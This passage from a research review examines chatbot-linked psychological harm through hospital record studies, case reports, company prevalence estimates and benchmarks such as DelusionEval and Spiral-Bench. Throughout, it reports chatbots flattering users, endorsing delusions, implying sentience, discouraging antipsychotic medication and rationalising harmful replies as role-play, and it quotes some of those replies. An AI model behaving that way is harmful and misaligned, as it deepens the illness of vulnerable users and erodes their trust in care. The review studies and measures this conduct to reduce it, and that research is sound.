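The largest gap in Moore's study is that it has no comparison group. Every participant reported harm, so the logs can't show which of the 28 codes distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. People who write novels with ChatGPT every evening may also receive encouragement in 65% of its messages and come to no harm. Moore and colleagues offer their codes only as a description of these conversations, not as a way to identify delusional ones. The same limit applies to *DelusionEval*, in which Moore, Mock and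 colleagues (2026) replay parts of the logs to other models.

Evidence from wider samples is less detailed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations from general use for replies that could distort a person's view of reality. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, ahead of false precision about uncertain matters. In most groups of similar conversations, the problem grew worse as the conversations went on. Users typically sought out the distortion and built on it. This resembles the spirals in Moore's logs, but the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. A chatbot may do damage by confirming a user's belief that their sister secretly resents them, even if the conversation never touches on consciousness or physics. The study rates the potential for distortion but doesn't track what users came to believe.

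*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) studies emotional overreliance in 155 transcripts donated by 130 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, who did not have to report harm before donating. The donors came from a survey of 303 people, 136 of whom chose not to share their conversations. Those with the most painful or embarrassing logs may have been among the people who declined.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examines how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users. It started with 553 donated transcripts and kept 145, leaving out those that were too short or were role-play unconnected with the user's real identity. This filter removed about four in five of the Character.AI transcripts but fewer than one in five from Replika. Leaving out fiction makes sense for a study of real distress, but it could exclude the early part of some harmful conversations. Sewell Setzer's conversations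 were with a *Game of Thrones* character, and some of the delusions in Moore's logs began as stories.

Someone could make the missing comparison fairly easily by running Moore's codes and software, which are public, on the logs of people who used ChatGPT as heavily as the 19 did and stayed well. But the companies hold those logs. Moore and colleagues have asked them to share anonymised data with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

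## How often harm occurs: psychiatric records and company counts

The logs of Moore's 19 participants can't be used to estimate what share of users come to harm. But hospitals hold psychiatric notes on hundreds of thousands of patients, and AI companies can run classifiers over the conversations of nearly everyone who uses their products. The company figures look far larger than the hospital figures, mostly because the two count different things.

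### Twenty-eight patients in Tennessee

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. They started with 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, looked for notes that contained AI-related keywords, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. After they discarded accidental matches, 73 people remained.

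Two raters sorted these patients by what the notes described. They put 28 in a group they called AI psychosis, meaning chatbot use had made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had a delusion that involved AI but no recorded chatbot use. The other 17 had used a chatbot for something ordinary, such as finding recipes.

Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with eight of 28 patients with delusions about AI and three of 17 ordinary users. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, said in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what they are starting to experience. That is plausible, and a chatbot will offer answers at any hour. But timing may explain part of the difference, because anyone who fell ill before ChatGPT came out had a first episode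 without it. Nearly half of the ordinary users had schizophrenia, which is usually a long illness, and many of them had probably been patients for years.

People may have had other psychiatric problems before their first psychotic episode. Of the 28, 25 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before.

The researchers also classified the chatbot's role in each case. In 18 cases (64%), they considered it an amplifier, which worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six, they considered it the object of the delusion. They considered it a catalyst, which they defined as setting off new symptoms in a previously healthy person, in only three. One case fitted none of the categories.

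Few patients could have counted as catalyst cases, because the definition requires someone previously healthy and only three of the 28 had no history of psychiatric medication. The low number therefore does not show that chatbots seldom start a psychosis. The researchers put nobody in a fourth category, "coauthor", which covered harmful stories that user and chatbot develop together over many messages. Mehta and colleagues found that kind of mutual reinforcement in chat logs, but it would be hard to recognise from clinical notes, which rarely contain the dialogue.

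According to the notes, 24 of the 28 cases occurred after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. The timing suggests that GPT-4o may have contributed, but more than half of the study period came after its release, and many more people were using chatbots by then. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish causation.

### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

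Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group later looked for evidence in the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings generated by ChatGPT, and found matches in 181 notes from the records of 126 patients.

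Two researchers read the notes and judged that 38 of these patients had used a chatbot in a way potentially harmful to their mental health. The main problem was delusions in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. Mania, obsessions, depression and several other problems each accounted for fewer than five cases. The group also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

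| | Vanderbilt | Central Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the records | 215,712 | 53,974 |
| Period | December 2022 to April 2026 | September 2022 to June 2025 |
| What counted as a case | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis, in a patient with a psychotic disorder | Chatbot use that may have contributed to any psychiatric symptom |
| Cases | 28 | 38 |
| Cases per 100,000 patients | 13 | 70 |

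The Danish rate is more than five times the American one largely because the two studies counted different cases, so the gap doesn't show that Danish patients are in more danger. The Danish researchers counted a patient with an eating disorder who used a chatbot to track calories, and a suicidal patient who asked one about methods. Vanderbilt's definition excluded both unless the patient was also psychotic. Counting only the 11 Danish patients with delusions gives a rate of 20 per 100,000, not far from the American rate of 13.

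The patients also differed. The Danish records come from specialist psychiatric services, while Vanderbilt's cover anyone who received mental health care at the centre, presumably including many people with milder problems, which would tend to lower its rate. But Vanderbilt's records run ten months later, into a time of heavier chatbot use, which should have raised it. Each figure covers roughly three years, so neither is an annual rate.

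Vanderbilt's rate also understates how common the problem is among the people most at risk. Only patients with a psychotic disorder could count as cases, but the researchers divided by all 215,712 patients. If one patient in 20 had such a disorder, for example, the rate among them would be about 260 per 100,000.

### What clinicians don't write down

Østergaard calls the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, and his figures support this. Only about one patient in 430 had a note that mentioned a chatbot, whether or not the note described harm. Surveys cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* found that between 25% and 50% of people had used one for their mental health. That range is probably too high for patients in general, because some of the surveys asked only people who already used chatbots. Even so, Danish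 clinicians must have recorded only a small fraction of their patients' chatbot use.

The most likely reason is that neither hospital system routinely asked patients about chatbots, so a note exists only if the subject came up and the clinician thought it worth recording. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models alongside psychiatric care, reports that some patients mention the chatbot but not what they told it. Clinicians seem to be noticing chatbot use more. In an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 77% said their patients used AI and 35% had patients who used it as an auxiliary therapist, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. Growing awareness also makes trends hard to interpret. The number of Danish notes about chatbots rose over time, and Østergaard attributes part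 of the rise to staff having learned to look for chatbot use.

Both studies also miss people who never see a psychiatrist, such as someone who loses a job and a marriage during a delusional spiral and then gradually recovers at home.

Gaps in the records can make harm look either more or less common than it was. A clinician is more likely to write about a chatbot that told a patient to stop taking medication than about one that suggested a recipe. The 38 potentially harmful cases were 30% of the 126 patients with a note about chatbot use, but the share among all patients who used chatbots was almost certainly much lower.

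### What a clinician can attribute to a chatbot

Case reports describe far fewer patients in far more detail. In the best of them, the clinicians also read the conversations.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional in California, Ms A, who had depression, anxiety and an attention disorder but had never been psychotic. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT warned her that it couldn't replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. When she kept pressing it over a second sleepless night, it listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. It added, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're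 at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with her dead brother.

Her logs show that the idea about her brother was hers and that ChatGPT helped turn it into a conviction. Pierre and his co-authors conclude that the chatbot facilitated the delusion. They can't say whether she would have become psychotic without it, because she was also sleepless and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

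Ms A's relapse makes the chatbot look less important. After she recovered, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She also went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5 and which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, following another stretch of poor sleep, the delusion about her brother returned, this time largely without the chatbot's encouragement. That doesn't rule out an effect the first time, because a person who has been psychotic once is at higher risk of relapse, and the belief was already familiar to her.

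A diagnosis can also change over time. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who became manic after months of messaging a chatbot that had suggested she had supernatural powers. About two months later she had a depressive episode, and her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She had a family history of mood disorders, so the chatbot may have hastened an illness that was already developing, or affected its symptoms.

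Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a case in which the chatbot's effect is even harder to separate from other causes. Their patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, had taken large amounts of psilocybin along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next week, he slept for about five hours over six nights and talked at length to GPT-4o about his spiritual awakening. In the transcript he gave the doctors, the chatbot told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also wrote, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it suggested that he didn't have it.

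Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution to the illness "speculative" and consider the drugs the more likely cause. The evidence that the chatbot affected his treatment is stronger. In the emergency department he refused an antipsychotic, citing the chatbot's advice, and the transcript confirms that it had discouraged him from taking the medication. But he may simply have disliked taking the antipsychotic. He accepted it after he was admitted, then declined it again weeks later, when his care plan restricted his use of chatbots.

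*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was already psychotic and on medication when he began spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. It agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His treatment team switched him to a long-acting injection, so he had no daily dose to skip. They also limited his chatbot use and found him a support group. Over about three months, his delusions became less intense. His doctors think the chatbot was probably one reason his earlier treatment failed, though not the only one. His improvement on the injection suggests that missed doses had been a problem, but the other changes may also have helped. It also doesn't show how many doses he would have missed without Noah.

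In both cases, the doctors could link the chatbot more firmly to a decision about medication than to the onset of the illness. A patient refuses medication on a particular day and can give a reason, which a transcript may confirm. Psychosis usually develops over weeks or months, and by the time a doctor sees the patient, sleep loss, drugs, stress and the chatbot have all been affecting them at the same time.

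Adding up published cases doesn't produce a rate either. In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) say they analyzed 35 reported instances, but their list includes opinion articles, a survey of 1,004 Chinese students, the whole Danish study, Moore's 19 participants and Chung's review of press coverage. One entry, a 56-year-old man with persecutory delusions who killed someone and then himself, appears to be Stein-Erik Soelberg. A case first reported in a newspaper can therefore reappear in the medical literature and be mistaken for independent clinical evidence.

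### OpenAI's weekly estimates

AI companies can look for signs of harm without relying on a doctor to ask about chatbot use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users showed signs of three problems in a given week. The company had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), and more than a billion by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The last column below applies the 2025 shares to the 2026 user count, on the untested assumption that the shares have stayed the same.

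| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | People, of 800 million | People, of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Adding up the rows would count some people twice, since one person can be both suicidal and strongly attached to the chatbot. Multiplying a week's figure by 52 to get a yearly total would be a worse mistake. If the same people write about suicide week after week, the number of people over a year may be not much above 1.2 million. If they are mostly different people each week, it could be many times higher. OpenAI's figures don't distinguish between the two.

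OpenAI stresses that such conversations are rare and difficult to detect, and their rarity makes even a good detector unreliable. If 0.07% of a million users are flagged, that is 700 people. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 unaffected users would produce about 500 of those flags, and only the other 200 or so would be people with real signs of psychosis or mania. This error rate is an illustration, because OpenAI didn't publish its own, but the company acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. A false positive could be a novelist who pastes in a character's monologue about hearing voices.

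The detector will also miss people. The 0.15% estimate for users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Adam Raine's early remark that the possibility of suicide calmed him, for example, states neither a plan nor an intention. OpenAI's estimate for messages, 0.05%, also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, so combining the two estimates won't show how many messages each suicidal person sends.

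OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its definitions and methods developed, and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. A lower figure next year could therefore result from a stricter definition, even if users had not changed.

### Anthropic's counts of conversations

Anthropic, which makes Claude, counted conversations rather than people in *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025). Its automated analysis of about 4.5 million conversations classed 2.9% as emotional or personal, meaning that the user wanted advice, coaching, counselling, company or role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

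These percentages probably understate how often people use chatbots for comfort. Many people use Claude for programming and other work, which lowers the emotional share, and Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use it. The researchers also left out conversations in which Claude was writing fiction, although some delusional spirals began in conversations of that kind. The 2.9% figure is not an estimate of harm, because it includes people who are in no danger, such as most of those who ask for advice about a difficult boss.

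*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, comes closer to measuring harm. It used an AI model to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for those that could seriously weaken a user's own judgment. About one conversation in 1,300 could severely distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a story of persecution. About one in 2,100 could severely distort the user's value judgments, as when Claude rules on whether a partner is a bad person. About one in 6,000 could lead the user to act against their own values, for instance by sending a Claude-written message that they would not have written themselves.

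The first of these rates is about 770 conversations per million. It can't be converted to a number of people without knowing how the conversations were spread among users. A delusional person who had 50 of these conversations would add 50 times as much to the count as someone whose year was ruined by a single long one.

OpenAI's classifiers look mainly for signs that the user is unwell or too attached to ChatGPT, regardless of how it replied. Anthropic's study rates how the conversation might affect the user, who may be well. If a chatbot gently steers a man with paranoid delusions towards a doctor, OpenAI's count would include the conversation but Anthropic's probably would not. Only Anthropic's would include one in which a chatbot wrongly persuades a healthy woman that her boss is plotting against her.

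### From signs of distress to harm

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The resemblance is almost certainly a coincidence, because the figures measure different things and could both be right even if they were far apart. Bergson's figure is the share of patients, over more than three years, whose notes describe a psychosis that a chatbot made worse. OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users, in one week, who may be psychotic or manic for any reason.

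Neither psychiatric records nor company counts show how the same people would have fared without the chatbot, so they can't show how much harm it caused. Some of these people would have been ill or suicidal anyway. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about one adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with 800 million weekly users will have many suicidal users.

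This is a reason not to read OpenAI's 1.2 million as a count of victims. It would include both a woman who tells ChatGPT about her plan, calls the crisis line it gives her and survives, and a man whom it encourages to die. The number still isn't reassuring, because if ChatGPT answered badly in one in 1,000 of these cases, that would be 1,200 people in a week. It might also have kept others alive.

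## Tests of how chatbots answer people in distress

Researchers can test how a chatbot answers suicidal or deluded users by sending it the kind of message such a person might write and grading the reply. This measures bad replies more directly than OpenAI's weekly counts, which don't show how often ChatGPT gives them. Some researchers ask a single question, some have a second language model play the user for many turns, and some replay part of a real conversation to see what a different chatbot would have written.

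### Single questions

Researchers can use a single question to test whether a chatbot will give out particular information or miss a particular warning sign. They can repeat the question and put it to every chatbot in the same words.

For *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain and colleagues at RAND had 13 clinicians grade 30 questions about suicide by how risky a direct answer would be. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered the questions in the riskiest group, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the safest group. For the questions in between, how often the chatbots answered directly bore little relation to the clinicians' grades.

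For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. To get a larger sample, they also sent their 60 prompts repeatedly through the developer interface, which programmers use to build a model into their own software. They judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. The group wrote its prompts to find failures, and the developer interface lacks some of the protections in the ChatGPT app, so the figure doesn't describe an ordinary teenager's experience. OpenAI said it was still working on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations.

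It is harder for a chatbot to recognize a risk that the user hasn't stated. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user mentions losing a job and then asks a factual question whose answer could help someone plan a suicide. GPT-5, which the testers had instructed to act as a therapist, simply answered the question.

Morrin and colleagues object that most safety tests grade only an end point like this one. They compare this to offering alcohol programmes only to people who are already jaundiced. Most of ChatGPT's replies to Adam Raine in the autumn of 2024 would probably have passed a test of single messages.

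### Simulated users

Some tests use a simulated user that reacts to what the chatbot writes, so one bad reply can lead to a worse one. Sam Paech, an independent researcher, released an early test of this kind, Spiral-Bench, in August 2025. Kimi K2, an open model, plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, some about conspiracies or AI consciousness and some with signs of mania. GPT-5 grades every reply for nine behaviours, including pushback, sycophancy and reinforcing delusions. In the first results, safety scores ranged from 22.4 to about 87, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*.

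The rankings depend on the simulated user. Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with the characters that Hua (2025) wrote for *AI Induced Psychosis*. Hua concludes that Claude was susceptible to Spiral-Bench's seeker in particular. A company could therefore fix its model's behaviour with one kind of character and leave it unchanged with others.

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues varied the user much more. They took 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide, and had GPT-5 rewrite each one for users of different age, sex and income. This produced 2,160 scenarios, half of them about children or teenagers. They ran these with GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Euryale, a model that hobbyists use for role-play. GPT-5-mini classified 37% of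 the replies as making harm more likely and 53% as making it less likely. The models tended to do worse with elderly users. Few of the lawsuits involve elderly users, but the documented cases include one, Thongbue Wongbandue.

The 37% is an average over four very different models, so it is a poor guide to any one product. The researchers generated the user's messages to follow the clinical stages of each condition, so the simulated user deteriorated no matter how good the replies were. "Worsens" was the judge's opinion of a reply, formed without seeing the earlier conversation.

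### The same distress with and without a delusion

*Lost in Delusion*, published in June 2026, makes a better comparison by testing chatbots on two versions of each fictional person, only one of which has a delusion. Aquilina and colleagues had a language model recombine details from their 40 source cases into 30 fictional people. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, played each person for 16 turns. The person begins with small talk, then mentions low mood, then trouble sleeping or concentrating, and in the last four turns self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone. Both versions share the same opening and level of distress, so if a chatbot responds worse to the one with the delusion, the delusion is the likely reason.

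The researchers tested six models. Fewer than 5% of replies to the deluded users from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to any degree. The share was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models. When the users had no delusion, the share was below 6% for every model.

Delusions also made some models less likely to suggest help when the user most needed it. In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B suggested professional or social support at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B suggested help more often when the user had a delusion.

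The weaker models could still identify distress. In separate runs, the researchers told each model to rate the user's distress before replying. In the last four turns, the models rated at least 88% of messages from deluded users "moderate", and at least 93% of those from the others. Aquilina and colleagues call this a gap between recognition and intervention. But the instruction to rate distress also made the models more likely to suggest help, and it isn't clear how much distress they would have recognised without it.

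The most useful instruction was for the model to check for delusional beliefs and then write itself advice on how to reply. This made the four open models agree with delusions less, but they often got the check wrong. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly found delusions in 62% of the messages that had none, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the real delusions.

The researchers suggest that each delusional premise a chatbot accepts makes later intervention harder. In conversations with deluded users, longer runs of accepted premises were correlated with fewer suggestions of help (−0.44). But a generally poor model would produce both, so the correlation doesn't establish that one leads to the other.

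### Replaying real conversations

Simulated delusions are tidier than real ones. For *DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, Moore and colleagues instead selected 589 passages of up to 20 messages each from real chat logs. The passages came from 18 of the 19 users whose logs they had already studied.

The test gives a new model the transcript up to one of the user's messages and asks for a reply. A model judge, GPT-5.1, scores the reply, and the software then discards it. For the user's next message, the model receives the original transcript, with the original chatbot's reply in place of its own. Every model therefore answers the same messages from the real user. The drawback is that the test can't show whether a model's reply would have calmed the user or made things worse.

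The researchers tested 16 behaviours from their earlier list, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. As in the earlier study, a reply counts as a match if the judge's score for that behaviour reaches a set cutoff. The rate of behaviour *a* is

*S*(*a*) = Σₕ Σᵤ *s*(*a*, *h*, *u*) / Σₕ *U*(*h*)

Here *s* is 1 if the model's reply to user message *u* in history *h* is a match and 0 if it isn't, and *U*(*h*) is the number of user messages in that history. The formula divides the number of matching replies by the total number of replies. If the histories for one behaviour contain 500 user messages and 100 replies match, the rate is 20%. Histories with more user messages affect the rate more.

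Four of the behaviours make up a "delusional" category: endorsing a delusion, claiming or implying sentience, claiming abilities the chatbot lacks, and mystical talk. Grok 4.20 had the highest rate, at about 70%. The rate was 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50.3% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

The individual behaviours are more informative than the category. This table gives the percentage of replies that matched each one, and each column uses a separate set of histories.

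| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Facilitates violence | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 14.6 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 9.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 0.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 6.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 4.6 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 14.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 1.8 | 5.7 |

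GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion. Most of its 15.6% came from mystical talk, which was flagged in 41.1% of its replies and can be harmless in a poem. But it could still go along with what a user claimed. When one user wrote that they had promised to make the chatbot feel things, GPT-5.4 agreed that they had and added, "That changes everything." The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replied to the same message that it had no feelings in the human sense.

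A low rate of bad behaviour doesn't mean a chatbot responds well to people in distress. Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed delusions, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of its replies, the lowest rate of any model tested.

Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, had a delusional rate of 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest in 31.1% of the relevant replies, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 10.7%. Having GPT-5.4 reason for longer before it replied made no clear difference. The researchers also read the reasoning of a large Qwen model and found that it often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. In one case, after the user wrote about travelling the world to tell people how the chatbot came to be, the model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense"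 but could be alive within the story.

### Selected passages and fallible judges

Moore and colleagues chose these histories because the conversations had gone badly. For each behaviour, software picked the passages where that behaviour was most frequent, and eight researchers then read them to confirm it was there. The rates therefore don't measure how often GPT-4o endorses delusions in general.

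The selection also makes later models look better than the original chatbots almost automatically. GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies in these passages, but when the researchers ran it again, the delusional rate fell from 86.2% to 50.3%. Much of that drop is probably chance, because a model's replies vary between runs and the researchers had picked the passages where the replies were worst. Moore and colleagues add that the real product may have behaved differently because of its system prompt, memory of other conversations or model version.

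Comparisons between the new runs are fairer, but they may still be biased against GPT-4o, because the passages focus on its weaknesses. That makes the results for Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more worrying, since both did worse than GPT-4o on passages chosen mostly for GPT-4o's failures. However, a model given 15 messages from an existing mystical romance may continue in the same style even if it would never have started one. A replay can't show whether Grok would have led these users into a delusion itself.

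The numbers for discouraging self-harm are based on histories from only six users, and those for discouraging violence on histories from four. Also, not every reply in a passage about self-harm needs to discourage it. If a user mentions suicide and then asks about dinner, a reply about dinner may count as a failure.

The judge, GPT-5.1, also makes mistakes. It agreed with the majority of human labellers on about 80% of a sample, and in the earlier study a model judge's flags for facilitating self-harm were especially unreliable. Such errors could inflate Grok's 14.9% for violence, but they affect the ranking less unless they favour some models over others. GPT-5.1 comes from the same company as the best-performing models, and OpenAI and Google helped fund the study. But *Lost in Delusion* used a Qwen model as the judge, and GPT-5.5 was still one of the two safest models. People who graded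 a sample of those replies agreed closely with the judge about safety, but they agreed much less, even with one another, about whether a reply dismissed the user's feelings.

### Longer conversations

Most tests stop after 20 messages or fewer, while the longest conversation in Moore's logs runs to thousands. To measure the effect of length, Moore and colleagues tested the same passages with more of the original conversation included before them, using only GPT-5.4. The model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies with no extra messages and in 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

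A long conversation could have this effect simply because it contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. To separate the two, the researchers fitted this equation to each category of behaviour:

*y* = α + β₁ × (extra messages / 100) + β₂ × (earlier share / 0.1) + error

Here *y* is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour, and the earlier share is the proportion of the chatbot's previous messages that showed it. β₁ is the effect of 100 more messages when that share stays the same. With each additional 100 messages, the chance of relationship behaviour, such as declarations of love, rose by about six percentage points, and the chance of delusional behaviour rose by about four. The chance that the chatbot discouraged self-harm or violence fell by about four points. Sycophancy and facilitating harm did not clearly change.

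Part of the increase from 30.0% to 41.1% may come from differences in the conversations tested. Passages near the start of a chat don't have 350 messages before them, so the researchers included them only in the shorter test. The people who write for that long may also be the hardest to answer well. To address this, the researchers repeated some of the other comparisons with a fixed set of passages.

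Conversation length doesn't affect every model's safety in the same way. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave models shorter and longer portions of an invented conversation with a user who becomes delusional. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, according to 404 Media. Futurism's *Hammer of Witches* reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation went on, while others became less safe. A short test would have made those two models look less safe than they were and the ones that got worse look safer.

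GPT-5.2 improved as conversations got longer, while its successor, GPT-5.4, got worse. This may be because the test conversations differed. A model can treat a long history as evidence that the user is unwell or as a story to continue. An invented user whose condition steadily worsens provides plenty of evidence, whereas in a real log the previous 350 messages might be mostly jokes, poems and affection.

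Developers can probably reduce the tendency of chatbots to give worse replies in long conversations. Morrin and colleagues describe a test that OpenAI published in October 2025, which used conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave good replies less often as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed fairly steady.

### The developer interface and the app

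Almost all of these tests use the developer interface, because software can send thousands of messages through it. Most people use an app or website, where the company adds a system prompt and may add filters or switch to a different model for sensitive messages.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond through the developer interface and on the ChatGPT website. They had Kimi K2 hold 20-turn conversations with both models in each setting, starting from 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening messages. For the website, research assistants copied each message by hand. OpenAI says the developer versions are the models that ChatGPT uses.

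GPT-4o behaved much worse through the developer interface than on the website. Sycophancy, escalation and other bad behaviours were nearly twice as strong through the interface, while referrals to help were about 40 times as frequent on the website. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website. Researchers therefore can't correct for the difference by assuming that the website is always safer.

On the website, GPT-4o's bad behaviours were three times as strong as GPT-5's, so the improvement isn't limited to the developer interface. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply. The two models recommended help about equally often, GPT-4o mostly near the beginning and GPT-5 increasingly towards the end, when the user was in more trouble. When one simulated user said they were calling a crisis line, then in an ambulance, then at the hospital, all while typing, GPT-5 responded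 as if nothing were strange.

This was a small study of 56 conversations, and the two people who graded each one agreed only moderately. When Paech tested the developer version of GPT-5 on these prompts in mid-August 2025, bad behaviours outweighed good ones by about ten to one. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues found roughly the reverse for a model with the same name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares a version dated 15 August with one dated 3 October, so an update may explain the change.

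### What the companies report about newer models

The newest model in the outside tests above is GPT-5.5. For models released from September 2026 onward, the only published results appear to come from the companies that made them.

The same model can score almost perfectly on one test and poorly on another. On OpenAI's standard test of harmful requests that include images, the August and October versions of GPT-5 both scored 99.4% for self-harm. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI scored the August version at 27% and the October version at 92%. Clinicians who compared 677 replies found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the October version than from GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than the automatic scores might suggest.

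OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, where the user's intent is clear only from the whole conversation. Astra also improved in all six categories of a test for users under 18, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI built its main set of difficult conversations from cases that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the scores don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use. As with DelusionEval, choosing cases this way tends to exaggerate a newer model's improvement, because the older model is tested on questions it is known to get wrong.

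Anthropic's reports are more mixed. In June 2026 it said that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changing the system prompt on its own website had largely dealt with this. In July it found that Claude Opus 5 gave longer and more detailed replies than desirable in some conversations about harm reduction, the approach that went wrong in Sam Nelson's case. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Those requests cover many subjects besides mental health. The system prompt on Anthropic's website again improved the results.

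A fix in Anthropic's system prompt protects people who use the company's own website, but it doesn't automatically protect those who use the same model through another company's app, since that company writes its own prompt. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* explains that Anthropic tests conversations about suicide without a system prompt in order to see the model's underlying tendencies. Those results may be the better guide to how a companion app built on Claude would respond.

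### Replies that pass and people who don't improve

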